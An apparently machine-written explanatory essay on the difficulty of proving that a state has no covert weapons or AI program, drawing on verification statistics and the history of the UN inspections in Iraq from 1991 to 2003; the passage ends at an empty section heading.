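# Why an accused state cannot prove it has no covert weapons or AI program

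## What it takes to show that something is absent

A covert program is forbidden weapons or AI work that a state runs without declaring it. A government that suspects another state of running one usually asks it to show that no such program exists. This is much harder than showing that one does exist, which takes only a single find, such as a hall of centrifuges, a store of nerve agent or a warehouse of unreported AI chips. The accused state has no equivalent evidence to offer, because however many buildings it opens, the accuser can still ask about another.

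This problem has come up many times in arms control. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and could not document it, and a US-led coalition invaded in 2003. South Africa, Iran and Syria have also faced demands for a full account. Since 2023, researchers have proposed international limits on training AI models, which would raise the same problem for computers.

### Declarations, and what a state may leave out of them

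Verification normally begins with a declaration, a state's formal account of the items, sites and activities that an agreement covers. Inspectors can ask whether the declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state has left out nothing that belongs there.

Correctness is much easier to check, because the declaration gives inspectors a list to work from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, uses a formula to decide how many listed items to test. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives the formula as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number that someone has tampered with, and β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the operator has emptied ten. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at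 least one empty container must open 21. If the operator has emptied only one, they must open 90.

The formula needs N, which comes from the state's declaration. Inspectors cannot sample a building that the state left off its list, however many containers they open elsewhere. Animal-health surveys have the same limit. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, excludes unsampled areas from its calculation of absence, so its result applies only to the remaining areas.

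One partial remedy is a material balance, an account that compares what a state made or imported with what it used, destroyed or still holds. If a plant began the year with 100 kg, received 50 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 120 kg. If a physical count finds only 118 kg, the other 2 kg are unaccounted for and may or may not exist. The IAEA expects no gap for countable items and investigates any it finds, but it expects some gap for powders and liquids because every measurement has an error. At a plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, the expected uncertainty is about 1%, so a plant handling 800 kg a year could come up about 8 kg short even if its operators were entirely honest. The IAEA estimates that 8 kg of plutonium might be enough to make a bomb.

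In proposals for AI, computing power takes the place of nuclear material. A training cluster is a group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train a model. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used in training, or on the number of chips that anyone may link. Because chips differ in speed, computing power can be counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so 1,000 chips with half that power count as 500. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. A large cluster needs power, cooling and networking, which helps outside observers find it. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military work, so finding it does not show what its owner does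 with it.

A threshold of this kind also gives "absence" a definite meaning. Nobody can show that a country does not contain a single infected cow or unregistered chip. Veterinary scientists therefore pick a low level of infection, the "design prevalence", and ask how likely their survey would have been to detect an infection at that level. A compute cap can set a similar threshold, so that the state has to show that it runs no hidden cluster above a certain size.

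### How far a clean search should move an accuser

A clean search is an inspection or survey that finds nothing forbidden. How much it should reassure an accuser depends on how likely the accuser already thought it was that the state is hiding something (p), and on the chance that the search would find a covert program if there were one (the detection probability, d). To find a program, inspectors must look in the right place and recognise what is there. If they visit half of the possible sites, with instruments that would identify the program nine times in ten, d is only 0.45.

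The accuser's belief after a clean search should be:

P(hidden | nothing found) = p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)]

This is Bayes' theorem, and animal-health authorities use it to decide whether a country is free of a disease. If 50 of 100 imaginary states hide a program (p = 0.5) and inspectors search them all with d = 0.8, they catch 40 of the 50 guilty states. The other 60 states get a clean result, and ten of those are guilty, so the belief that a state is hiding a program falls from 50% to about 17% after a clean result.

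Now suppose that the accuser thinks these states hide things well and puts d, the chance that inspectors catch a guilty state, at 0.1. The inspectors catch five of the 50 guilty states. Of the 95 states that pass, 45 are guilty, so the accuser's belief that a state is guilty falls only from 50% to about 47% when it passes. The inspectors may have visited the same sites with the same instruments in both cases, and the results differ only because the accuser has changed its opinion of how well the states hide things.

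| Belief before the search | After a clean search, d = 0.8 | After a clean search, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 47% |
| 90% | 64% | 89% |

The bottom row shows a state with a bad record. Past deception gives an accuser reason to raise p and lower d, and the two changes compound. Even after a good search, the accuser believes such a state is more likely guilty than not. Whether the accuser then attacks also depends on other factors, including what it expects to lose by waiting.

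The formula assumes that an innocent state always passes. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that veterinary scientists usually make the same assumption because they follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false. Weapons inspectors cannot always do that. A fermenter that could make either vaccines or anthrax may stay ambiguous for years, and an innocent state that owns one does not get a clean result.

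### Why a second search may add nothing

If a second search could fail independently of the first, the same formula applies again, starting from the first result. At d = 0.8, the belief falls from 50% to 17% after the first search and to about 4% after the second. Weak searches also add up, and about fifteen independent searches at d = 0.1 would lower the belief about as much as one at 0.8.

Independence is a strong condition, though, because a d of 0.8 can describe two different situations. Inspectors might have an 80% chance of noticing any given program, depending on luck and alertness on the day, in which case a second visit gives them another 80% chance. Or they might be certain to find a program in four-fifths of the possible hiding places and unable to find one in the remaining fifth, say because their instruments do not work deep underground. In that case, any program that survives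 one clean search is in that last fifth, and further searches of the same kind leave the belief at 17%. The IAEA makes the equivalent point about measurement, that repetition reduces random error but not systematic error.

Rockwood recounts in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the IAEA concentrated for about twenty years on declared material at declared facilities. Inspectors looked for secret production inside those facilities but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Hans Blix, who headed the agency in the 1990s, compared this approach to hunting for a lost key beside a street lamp because the light is better there. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine program in 1991 exposed the gap. Clean visits to declared sites, however many, provided almost no evidence about undeclared ones.

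An unbroken run of favourable findings can even count against a state. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed that if an observer allows for some small chance that the whole process has failed, then past a certain point further agreement among observations lowers confidence in the conclusion. They applied this to archaeological and legal evidence, and to cryptographers' tests for prime numbers, where they found that some standard analyses understate the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2^80.

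Suppose that one visit in ten to an innocent site normally turns up some harmless oddity, such as a mislabelled drum or a missing invoice. The chance of 50 visits without an oddity is then about 0.5%. If inspectors initially saw a 5% chance that someone was warning the sites and tidying them beforehand, and if tidied sites never produce oddities, they should now put that chance at about 91%. The 50 clean visits are therefore much weaker evidence of innocence than they first appear, though they do not show that the state is guilty.

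Time sets another limit, because a state that had no program last year may have started one since. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, describes how negative findings build confidence until the risk of a new introduction cancels what each further round adds. If there is a 2% chance each year that a state starts a program, and inspectors search once a year with an independent 80% chance of finding one, the accuser's estimate of the probability that a program exists settles at about 2.5% just before each search and 0.5% just after it, however many years the searches continue to find nothing.

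### Missing evidence and missing records

People on both sides of such disputes quote the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. For an accuser who is not already certain, this is strictly true only when d is zero, meaning the search could not have found the program. At any higher d, a clean search is evidence of absence, though it may be very weak. At d = 0.01, it lowers the accuser's belief that the program exists from 50% to 49.7%, a difference small enough to ignore, but at d = 0.8 the saying is clearly wrong.

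There is also a practical reason to treat a clean search as evidence. Brewer, a philosopher who writes about geology, argues that reasoning from missing evidence is useful because it gives researchers a framework for examining its assumptions. In an arms dispute, an accuser who must estimate d has to say how the state could have hidden the program. Inspectors can then check whether that method would work.

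A missing record seems to suggest guilt, but how strongly it does so depends on how often an honest state would lack the record compared with a guilty one. Suppose that 90% of honest states could produce a certificate of destruction, and only 30% of guilty states could. A missing certificate is then seven times as likely from a guilty state (70% against 10%), and it raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 88%. Now suppose that the destruction took place in wartime or under orders to write nothing down, so that only 10% of honest states and 5% of guilty ones could produce a certificate. A missing certificate then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 51%.

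The dispute is therefore about what records an honest government would have kept. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003), head of the UN inspectors in Iraq, listed papers that the Iraqi state should have had in its archives: budgets, requests for funds, letters of credit, bills of lading, and reports on production and losses. It is reasonable to expect a working bureaucracy to keep such records, but much less reasonable to expect them for an operation it carried out in secret. An accuser who expects the same records for both will mistake a mere lack of paperwork for concealment.

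The IAEA counts falsified records among the standard methods of concealment. The records a state produces are therefore evidence of its innocence only to the extent that a guilty state would have had trouble forging them.

### Proof, sufficient evidence and the burden of proof

Logic does not rule out proving a negative, since anyone can prove that there is no elephant in a room. Proof becomes difficult when there is too much to search or the instruments are unreliable. Meletis and colleagues state that to be certain a population is free of an infection, someone must test every individual with a test that never errs. No country can do this for its cattle, and none could do the equivalent for its buildings. Blix conceded in writing to the IAEA's board in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

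Inspectors and governments routinely act on less than certainty. The IAEA draws a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use when it has evaluated everything it knows about the state and found no sign of diversion or undeclared work. European law has also changed its wording to reflect the lack of certainty. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* reports that in 2013 the EU replaced the status of "free" of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, with "negligible risk".

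How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under one standard that Meletis and colleagues describe, testers multiply the chance of a missed infection by the damage it would do and compare the result with the cost of more testing. A remaining doubt of 4% may be acceptable to a cattle importer but not to a government that fears a nuclear weapon. The choice is also political. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each figure was a judgment about how much uncertainty that government should accept. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

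The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries it. In disease control, the standard test instead assumes that an infection is present until survey data make that improbable. In 2003 Iraqi officials argued that, like a criminal defendant, they should be presumed innocent unless there was evidence against them. Blix replied that the inspectors presumed neither guilt nor innocence, and that "presumptions do not solve the problem". But the Security Council had already put the burden on Iraq, requiring it to hand over forbidden items or supply evidence that none remained.

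There is a good argument for requiring the accused state to supply the evidence, because it knows its own sites, staff and files and can usually do so more easily than anyone else can. But an innocent state may have nothing left to produce. A legal duty to supply records cannot restore files that officials burned years earlier, and it does not make the state's failure to supply them stronger evidence of guilt.

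## 1991 to 1998: Iraq destroys weapons in secret and cannot document it

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, including related parts, stocks and factories. It then had to surrender all of this for destruction under international supervision. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological and missile programs, and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear program.

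The order of these steps mattered because inspectors who watched the destruction of a declared weapon could cross it off the list, and nobody would have to prove anything about it later. Iraq also accepted wider inspection rights than any earlier UN inspectors had held. According to the 2006 *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff and take samples.

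Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to comply. The Council had cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade after the invasion. It agreed to keep the sanctions until Iraq had disarmed and to review them every 60 days, according to *Iraq*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the inspections, so every open question about a missing weapon could prolong the embargo. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, weakened this incentive by saying that the United States opposed lifting the sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed.

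### The secret destruction

In the spring of 1991, the Iraqi presidency collected reports on the weapons the country's forces still held. A committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then decided to declare only some of them, mainly the older ones. UNSCOM reconstructed these decisions years later in its report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). In its first declarations, on 18 April 1991, Iraq disclosed part of its missile and chemical arsenals and denied having any biological weapons.

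In June, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear weapons equipment that Iraq had hidden from them. Soon afterwards Iraq decided to get rid of much of what it had held back, with no inspectors present. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) reports that, according to Iraqi officials, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, gave the order in early July. Crews blew up missiles and warheads in the desert and buried the pieces. They melted other items in foundries, threw some into rivers and poured nerve agent onto the ground. The resolution required supervision, so this unilateral destruction was illegal however thorough it was.

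Iraq kept the destruction secret for about nine months and admitted it in March 1992, after UNSCOM had said it had evidence of hidden weapons. Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, compared what Iraq had first declared with what it had held back (Butler 1998, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*). "Special" warheads are those built to carry chemical or biological agents.

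| Weapons | Declared | Held back | Share held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
| Special warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All | 100% |

The chemical figure is easy to misread because most of the hidden items were empty casings. The United Nations report lists 29,662 chemical and biological munitions that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed, of which only 854 were filled. By comparison, inspectors supervised the destruction of 21,825 filled munitions. (Butler's larger total may include some 16,000 munitions, nearly all empty shells, that UNSCOM accounted for without destroying.) But the 854 included some of the most worrying weapons, among them the 45 special warheads and 157 bombs that Iraq later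 said had held biological agents.

### The biological program and the documents from the farm

Iraq continued to deny that it had ever had a biological weapons program. In late 1994, UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988, far more than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used. Iraq replied that the medium was for medical diagnosis and supplied papers to support this. It later admitted that it had "recreated" the papers, and UNSCOM learned that health departments had been asked to sign false receipts. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the medium to make biological agents. On 1 July, Iraq conceded that it had produced anthrax spores and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons.

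Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan on 8 August. Nine days later Iraq withdrew a biological declaration it had submitted earlier that month and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Officials blamed Kamal for the concealment and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where the inspectors collected 150 crates of documents.

The crates held more than a million pages. Research reports among them supported much of what Iraq had said about its chemical weapons and gave UNSCOM a good understanding of that research. But only about 200 documents concerned biology, many of them reprints from foreign journals, and none came from the Ministry of Defence. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before Iraq took the inspectors there. UNSCOM concluded that someone had sorted the papers before the inspectors arrived, though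 it could not say what the containers had held.

In 1996 and 1997 Iraq submitted new declarations on all three programs. An international panel of experts found the biological declaration of June 1996 deficient, and UNSCOM then gave Iraq a list of what was missing. The next version, in September 1997, contained almost nothing new, and experts found it inadequate in three further reviews.

### How UNSCOM built a material balance

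UNSCOM's main tool, the material balance, worked best for the Scud-type missiles that Iraq had bought abroad. The supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other parts, which confirmed a starting total of 819 missiles. The United Nations report assigns each missile to an event.

| Event | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
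| War with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some launches |
| Tests and experiments | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some tests |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of nearly all launches |
| Supervised destruction, 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
| Unilateral destruction, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and excavated remains |

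To check the last row, inspectors dug up the destruction sites in 1996 and 1997 and sent pieces to laboratories, which identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. This is strong evidence because the total of 819 came from the supplier's list. Iraq could have falsified its own records of launches and destruction, but it could not change that list to match.

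Inspectors used interviews and aerial photographs to check dates and places. Butler described how Iraqi officials took inspectors to the spots at Bismayah where they said crews had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spots with crosses visible from the air, then compared them with photographs from that month, which showed no destruction there.

The method worked less well for missile parts that Iraq had made or assembled itself. UNSCOM first tried to count the engine components, but Iraq said that it had melted most of them. UNSCOM then tried to account for them by weight. Iraq declared a total of about 108 tonnes and said that 77 tonnes of this had gone to foundries. It presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than enough metal to match its claim. But only 24 ingots showed traces of missile parts, and the foundries had been melting other scrap at the same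 time.

Eventually UNSCOM asked outside experts what Iraq could have built. They judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, with production problems, but could not make or assemble the gyroscopes needed for guidance. Their assessment gave some idea of the danger from any missing parts, but did not show where those parts had gone.

### Liquids and bacteria

Bulk materials were even harder to account for. Iraq declared that it had imported 2,895 tonnes of oxidiser (the liquid that lets missile fuel burn) of a type usable only in the banned missiles. It said that launches and tests had used 2,436 tonnes, that inspectors had seen 52 tonnes destroyed, and that it had secretly destroyed the other 407. These figures add up exactly, but Iraq supplied no documents for the imports or the secret destruction, and the figure for launches and tests was based mainly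 on how much each launch should have required. A 5% error in that figure would be about 122 tonnes.

The clearest example is VX, a nerve agent. Iraq said it had made 3.9 tonnes and had poured the last 1.5 tonnes onto the ground. Inspectors tested soil from the dump sites and found traces of a VX breakdown product and of a chemical used to stabilise VX. This supported Iraq's claim that it had dumped VX there, but no test could establish whether the amount was 1.5 tonnes or a small fraction of that. Missiles were easier to account for because inspectors could dig up the engines, count them and use the serial numbers to identify each missile.

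UNSCOM also had no reliable figure for how much biological agent Iraq had produced. Iraq provided a production report only for 1990. It estimated how much agent it had made in the other years, then used those estimates to calculate how much growth medium it must have consumed. UNSCOM therefore could not use the consumption figures as an independent check on production.

Iraq declared, for example, that it had acquired 1,500 kg of peptone, one ingredient of the medium, and had used 45 kg, lost 705 kg and had 750 kg left. It said that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone from a school where staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any peptone, and suspected that Iraq had chosen the 705 kg figure to make the account balance.

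UNSCOM estimated from its own import data that at least 520 kg of yeast extract, another ingredient, was unaccounted for. That was enough to grow 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, about three times what Iraq had declared, but UNSCOM had no evidence that Iraq had used the extract this way. The weights were also uncertain, because many of the containers that inspectors destroyed in 1996 were open or had the wrong labels.

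### How corrections damaged Iraq's credibility

Many of Iraq's new statements brought its account closer to the physical evidence, but each one also showed that an earlier statement had been false. Before March 1992, Iraq claimed it had lost several imported launchers in the war with Iran. It then said it had destroyed them in July 1991. In August 1997, after UNSCOM checked the aerial photographs, Iraq moved the date to October 1991. The final version fitted the photographs, but it meant that Iraq had kept working launchers for months after their supposed destruction. According to Butler, it also meant that Iraq had coached the witnesses who confirmed the July date.

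Physical evidence could mislead inspectors too. In April 1992 they counted 43 nose cones at a site where Iraq said it had destroyed 45 chemical warheads. Iraq later admitted it had planted about 25 of the cones, because 25 of the 45 warheads had been biological and it was still hiding that program. Later excavations recovered the remains of 43 to 45 real chemical and biological warheads, so Iraq's total was roughly right, even though it had faked some of the evidence.

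Iraq also revised its account to fit new laboratory results. It had declared five warheads filled with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. After laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven warheads, Iraq suggested in July 1998 that it had filled 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin, but offered no documents to support the change. A state can make even a false account match the tests by revising it after each one, so the match gave UNSCOM little reason to believe the new figures.

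Iraq made its most damaging admission in 1996, about its missile engine program. It said it had kept the most important parts and tools out of the 1991 destruction and had secretly destroyed them between March and May 1992, around the time it was telling UNSCOM that the destruction was already over. After 1995 UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council, because most of them were based on Iraq's own declarations.

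### Iraq's reasons and UNSCOM's complaint

Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that they had kept weapons for about two months after the resolution because the country's existence was under threat. According to UNMOVIC, they said they had then destroyed the weapons to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", and had not meant to mislead anyone. In a letter to the Council in November 1997, Iraq explained the lack of records by saying that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". It blamed other gaps on leaks, spoilage and poor bookkeeping. For example, Iraq calculated that 5,650 tonnes of the chemicals used to make chemical weapons should have remained in January 1991, but it could identify only 3,915 tonnes.

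UNSCOM found Iraq's description of how it blew up the special warheads generally plausible, and Butler acknowledged that some of Iraq's other accounts had proved correct. Iraq was not responsible for every gap. UNSCOM could not verify the purchase of several thousand tonnes of chemicals because foreign suppliers had not provided the information it requested.

But Iraq's explanation for the missing records changed. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, reports that Iraq claimed in 1992 that the destruction "had not been fully documented or recorded". The 1997 letter said that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded", although Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the destroyed missiles in late 1995. UNSCOM complained that Iraq had repeatedly denied having documents that inspectors later found or Iraq later produced.

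In July 1998, inspectors at the Iraqi air force headquarters found one such document, a record of chemical bombs used in the 1980s. It listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared using, so Iraq might have had 6,000 more left in 1991 than anyone had counted. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

UNSCOM inferred that Iraq still had the records needed to settle the main questions. This inference was reasonable for records of purchases, production and military planning, but less so for records of the secret destruction in 1991. Iraq's false statements about some documents did not prove that it had all the others.

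In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, arguing that reversing the burden of proof would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information.

### The account when the inspectors left

Iraq suspended cooperation that month and stopped the remaining monitoring on 31 October. It resumed cooperation in November, when the United States and Britain were about to attack, but cooperation soon broke down again. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, hours before the two countries began three days of air strikes. Iraq declared that inspections were finished.

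UNSCOM's January 1999 report therefore describes an unfinished investigation. UNSCOM was highly confident in the count of chemical weapons items that Iraq had handed over, which included 411 tonnes of bulk agent. It was less confident about the losses that Iraq attributed to wartime bombing, and least confident about the weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. It could not confirm that Iraq had melted 15,900 empty munitions or that it had lost 550 shells of mustard agent after the war. Iraq argued that the mustard would have decayed by then, but inspectors recovered a dozen other shells whose agent was still 94 to 97% pure.

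The missile account was nearly complete for imported missiles but not for those Iraq had made. The 1995 inventory listed seven Iraqi-made missiles as destroyed, but inspectors found no trace of them. Iraq said they had been for training. Inspectors also found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads. UNSCOM could not draw up any balance for biological weapons and had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents and weapons.

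UNSCOM acknowledged that even the firmer results had a limit. In many cases it had compared the evidence with totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had independently verified. Such a comparison could show that a declaration was correct, but not that it was complete.

In February 1999 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of nuclear material usable in weapons, but it could not rule out hidden items. In March a UN panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned programs were gone but that important questions remained. It warned that the risk of Iraq rebuilding the programs would grow if inspectors stayed out. UNSCOM's successor did not begin inspections until November 2002.

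## 2002 to 2003: inspectors find no stocks but the records are still missing

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, sponsored by the United States and Britain, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" with its duty to disarm. Iraq had to give inspectors from UNMOVIC and the IAEA immediate access to any site, including presidential sites, and let them interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country. It also had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programs and, within 30 days, submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration.

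False statements or omissions in that declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach", a legal term for a serious violation. Council members disagreed about what would follow such a breach. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), France was satisfied that the text ruled out an automatic use of force. The US representative said nothing in the text stopped a state from defending itself against Iraq.

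These terms put Iraq in a difficult position if it had already disarmed. It would have no weapons to declare and hand over, and a government convinced that it was still armed would read a truthful declaration of none as an omission. To be believed, Iraq had to attach evidence that the weapons were gone.

### The declaration of December 2002

On 7 December, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. It repeated that Iraq had held no banned weapons when the inspectors left in 1998 and had made none since. Twelve days later, Blix (2002) gave a first assessment in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*. The biological part was essentially a rearranged copy of the 1997 declaration, which experts had already found inadequate. The chemical and missile parts mostly repeated declarations from 1996. Most of the new material concerned work since 1998 that Iraq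 said was permitted.

Blix added that most of the old questions remained open only because Iraq's account lacked supporting evidence. In a few cases, including anthrax, UNMOVIC had information that seemed to contradict that account. UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim that it had no weapons, and repeating the claim at greater length did not help.

Inspectors could attempt a material balance for Iraq's older programs, but for the years since 1998 Iraq declared no banned activity, so there were no figures to compare. UNMOVIC wanted instead to find out where former weapons scientists now worked and what Iraq had bought. But Iraq had failed to identify the supplier properly for almost 500 missile-related imports, often describing foreign goods as coming from the "local market". It also named only about 400 people from its past programs, although UNSCOM had collected more than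 3,500 names. Iraq could have avoided both failures whether or not it had weapons.

### What the inspectors found

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. By the end of February, teams had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). They gave no notice, nearly always got in promptly and saw no convincing sign that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. They took more than 300 chemical and biological samples and had screened about three-quarters of them, with results consistent with Iraq's declarations.

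The teams found few banned items. In January they found 12 chemical rocket warheads at a military depot. An Iraqi commission then found four more at another depot, and inspectors later found two more there. None of the 18 held chemical agent. Iraq said it had overlooked the first 12 since 1991, but Blix (2003) pointed out in *An Update on Inspection* that the bunker was relatively new, so someone must have moved them there in the past few years. He thought the warheads might be an oversight or "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Inspectors also found a litre of a chemical used to make mustard agent, and an undeclared drone whose range they had not yet established.

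Iraq itself declared the clearest violation, reporting that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit. In February a panel of foreign experts confirmed that the missile was illegal, and UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it. By 7 March crews had destroyed 34 missiles under supervision. In 1991 the Council had meant disarmament to work this way, but the process required a missile that experts could assess and inspectors could watch being destroyed.

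Inspectors found no hidden factories and no stocks of chemical or biological weapons except some mustard agent that UNSCOM had sealed in 1998. How much this should have reassured an accuser depended on where the accuser thought the weapons were. Several governments had told UNMOVIC that Iraq made biological agents in sets of three trucks. Thousands of trucks in Iraq could have been used this way, and the owners could have dismantled the equipment before the inspectors arrived. Other reports described underground plants, but most gave no usable location. Teams examined some sites with ground-penetrating radar and found nothing, but UNMOVIC acknowledged that the teams might have missed a hidden entrance. An accuser who believed these reports would have thought inspectors were unlikely to detect the weapons, and so would have learned little from 550 inspections.

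The inspections also tested the intelligence. One tip led inspectors to a scientist's home that held about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers. Other tips led to sites with no banned items, according to *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). A failed tip is evidence about its source as well as the site, so it should have lowered an accuser's confidence in that source's other reports.

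Some governments suspected that Iraq had removed evidence from sites before inspectors visited. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, made this case to the Council on 5 February 2003. His evidence included an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents, and satellite images of a munitions depot showing trucks that US analysts had identified as decontamination vehicles. Blix answered that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions at the site could have been routine.

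### Bombs, anthrax and growth medium

In his reports to the Council, Blix returned several times to three gaps in Iraq's accounts. Part of the evidence for each gap came from Iraq's own documents.

Iraq had declared that it dropped about 19,500 chemical bombs during its war with Iran. Iraqi officials now handed over the air force document they had taken back from an inspector in 1998, and it recorded only about 13,000 bombs between 1983 and 1988. That left some 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq said the officer who compiled the document in 1995 had no figures from three airbases, because their records were lost when occupying forces overran them in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March.

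The number alone therefore could not show whether Iraq never dropped the missing 6,500 bombs or dropped them without recording it in this document. If the bombs did exist, those filled with mustard were the main concern, because mustard in Iraqi artillery shells was still highly pure after 12 years. Iraq's sarin, a nerve agent, had usually become too impure to use within a year.

The anthrax gap involved more inference. Iraq said it had made about 8,445 litres and that, in the summer of 1991, it had destroyed whatever remained. A 1990 annual report from its main factory, Al Hakam, supported the figure for that year. But UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and an Iraqi scientist had testified that the fermenters there were running in early January 1991. UNMOVIC calculated that this plant and Al Hakam could together have made about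 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of that month. This would have taken 140 kg of yeast extract, less than the 167 kg Iraq had declared lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also had unpublished information, which it considered credible, that Iraq had held about 7,000 litres more biological agent during the Gulf War than it had declared.

UNMOVIC believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from the Al Hakam factory before the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, which would have meant bringing the anthrax back. UNMOVIC thought this improbable because officials were disguising the factory at the time and inspectors might visit at any moment. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

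Each step was plausible, but the conclusion depended on all of them. If four steps each have an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before, the chance that all four are right is about 41%. The last step was especially weak, because Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax wherever it was stored, or at a later date. UNMOVIC recognised that Iraq might have destroyed it later, and asked for proof if so.

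The third gap concerned about 650 kg of bacterial growth medium, enough for roughly 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Iraq had told a UN panel about this import in February 1999. Its December 2002 declaration included the submission to that panel, but without the table that listed the import. The pages had been renumbered, so the omission appeared deliberate to Blix. On 24 January Iraq's foreign minister wrote that "all imported quantities of growth media were declared". Blix told the Council that this statement was not evidence. In February Iraq acknowledged the import and said it had counted the medium among its losses.

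The omission made little sense as concealment, because the UN already had the table. The amount was also only about 1.5% of the 43 tonnes Iraq had imported. But the Security Council had specifically warned against omissions in Resolution 1441, and anyone could verify this one by comparing two documents.

UNMOVIC's own recount partly favoured Iraq. The overall growth medium account balanced to within a few percent, although two ingredients still had gaps that might matter. For yeast extract, UNMOVIC judged that more questions were unlikely to produce a more precise figure and were not worth asking. That removed one demand Iraq could not have met but did not change the anthrax estimate, since 140 kg was within the margin of error.

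### The 29 clusters

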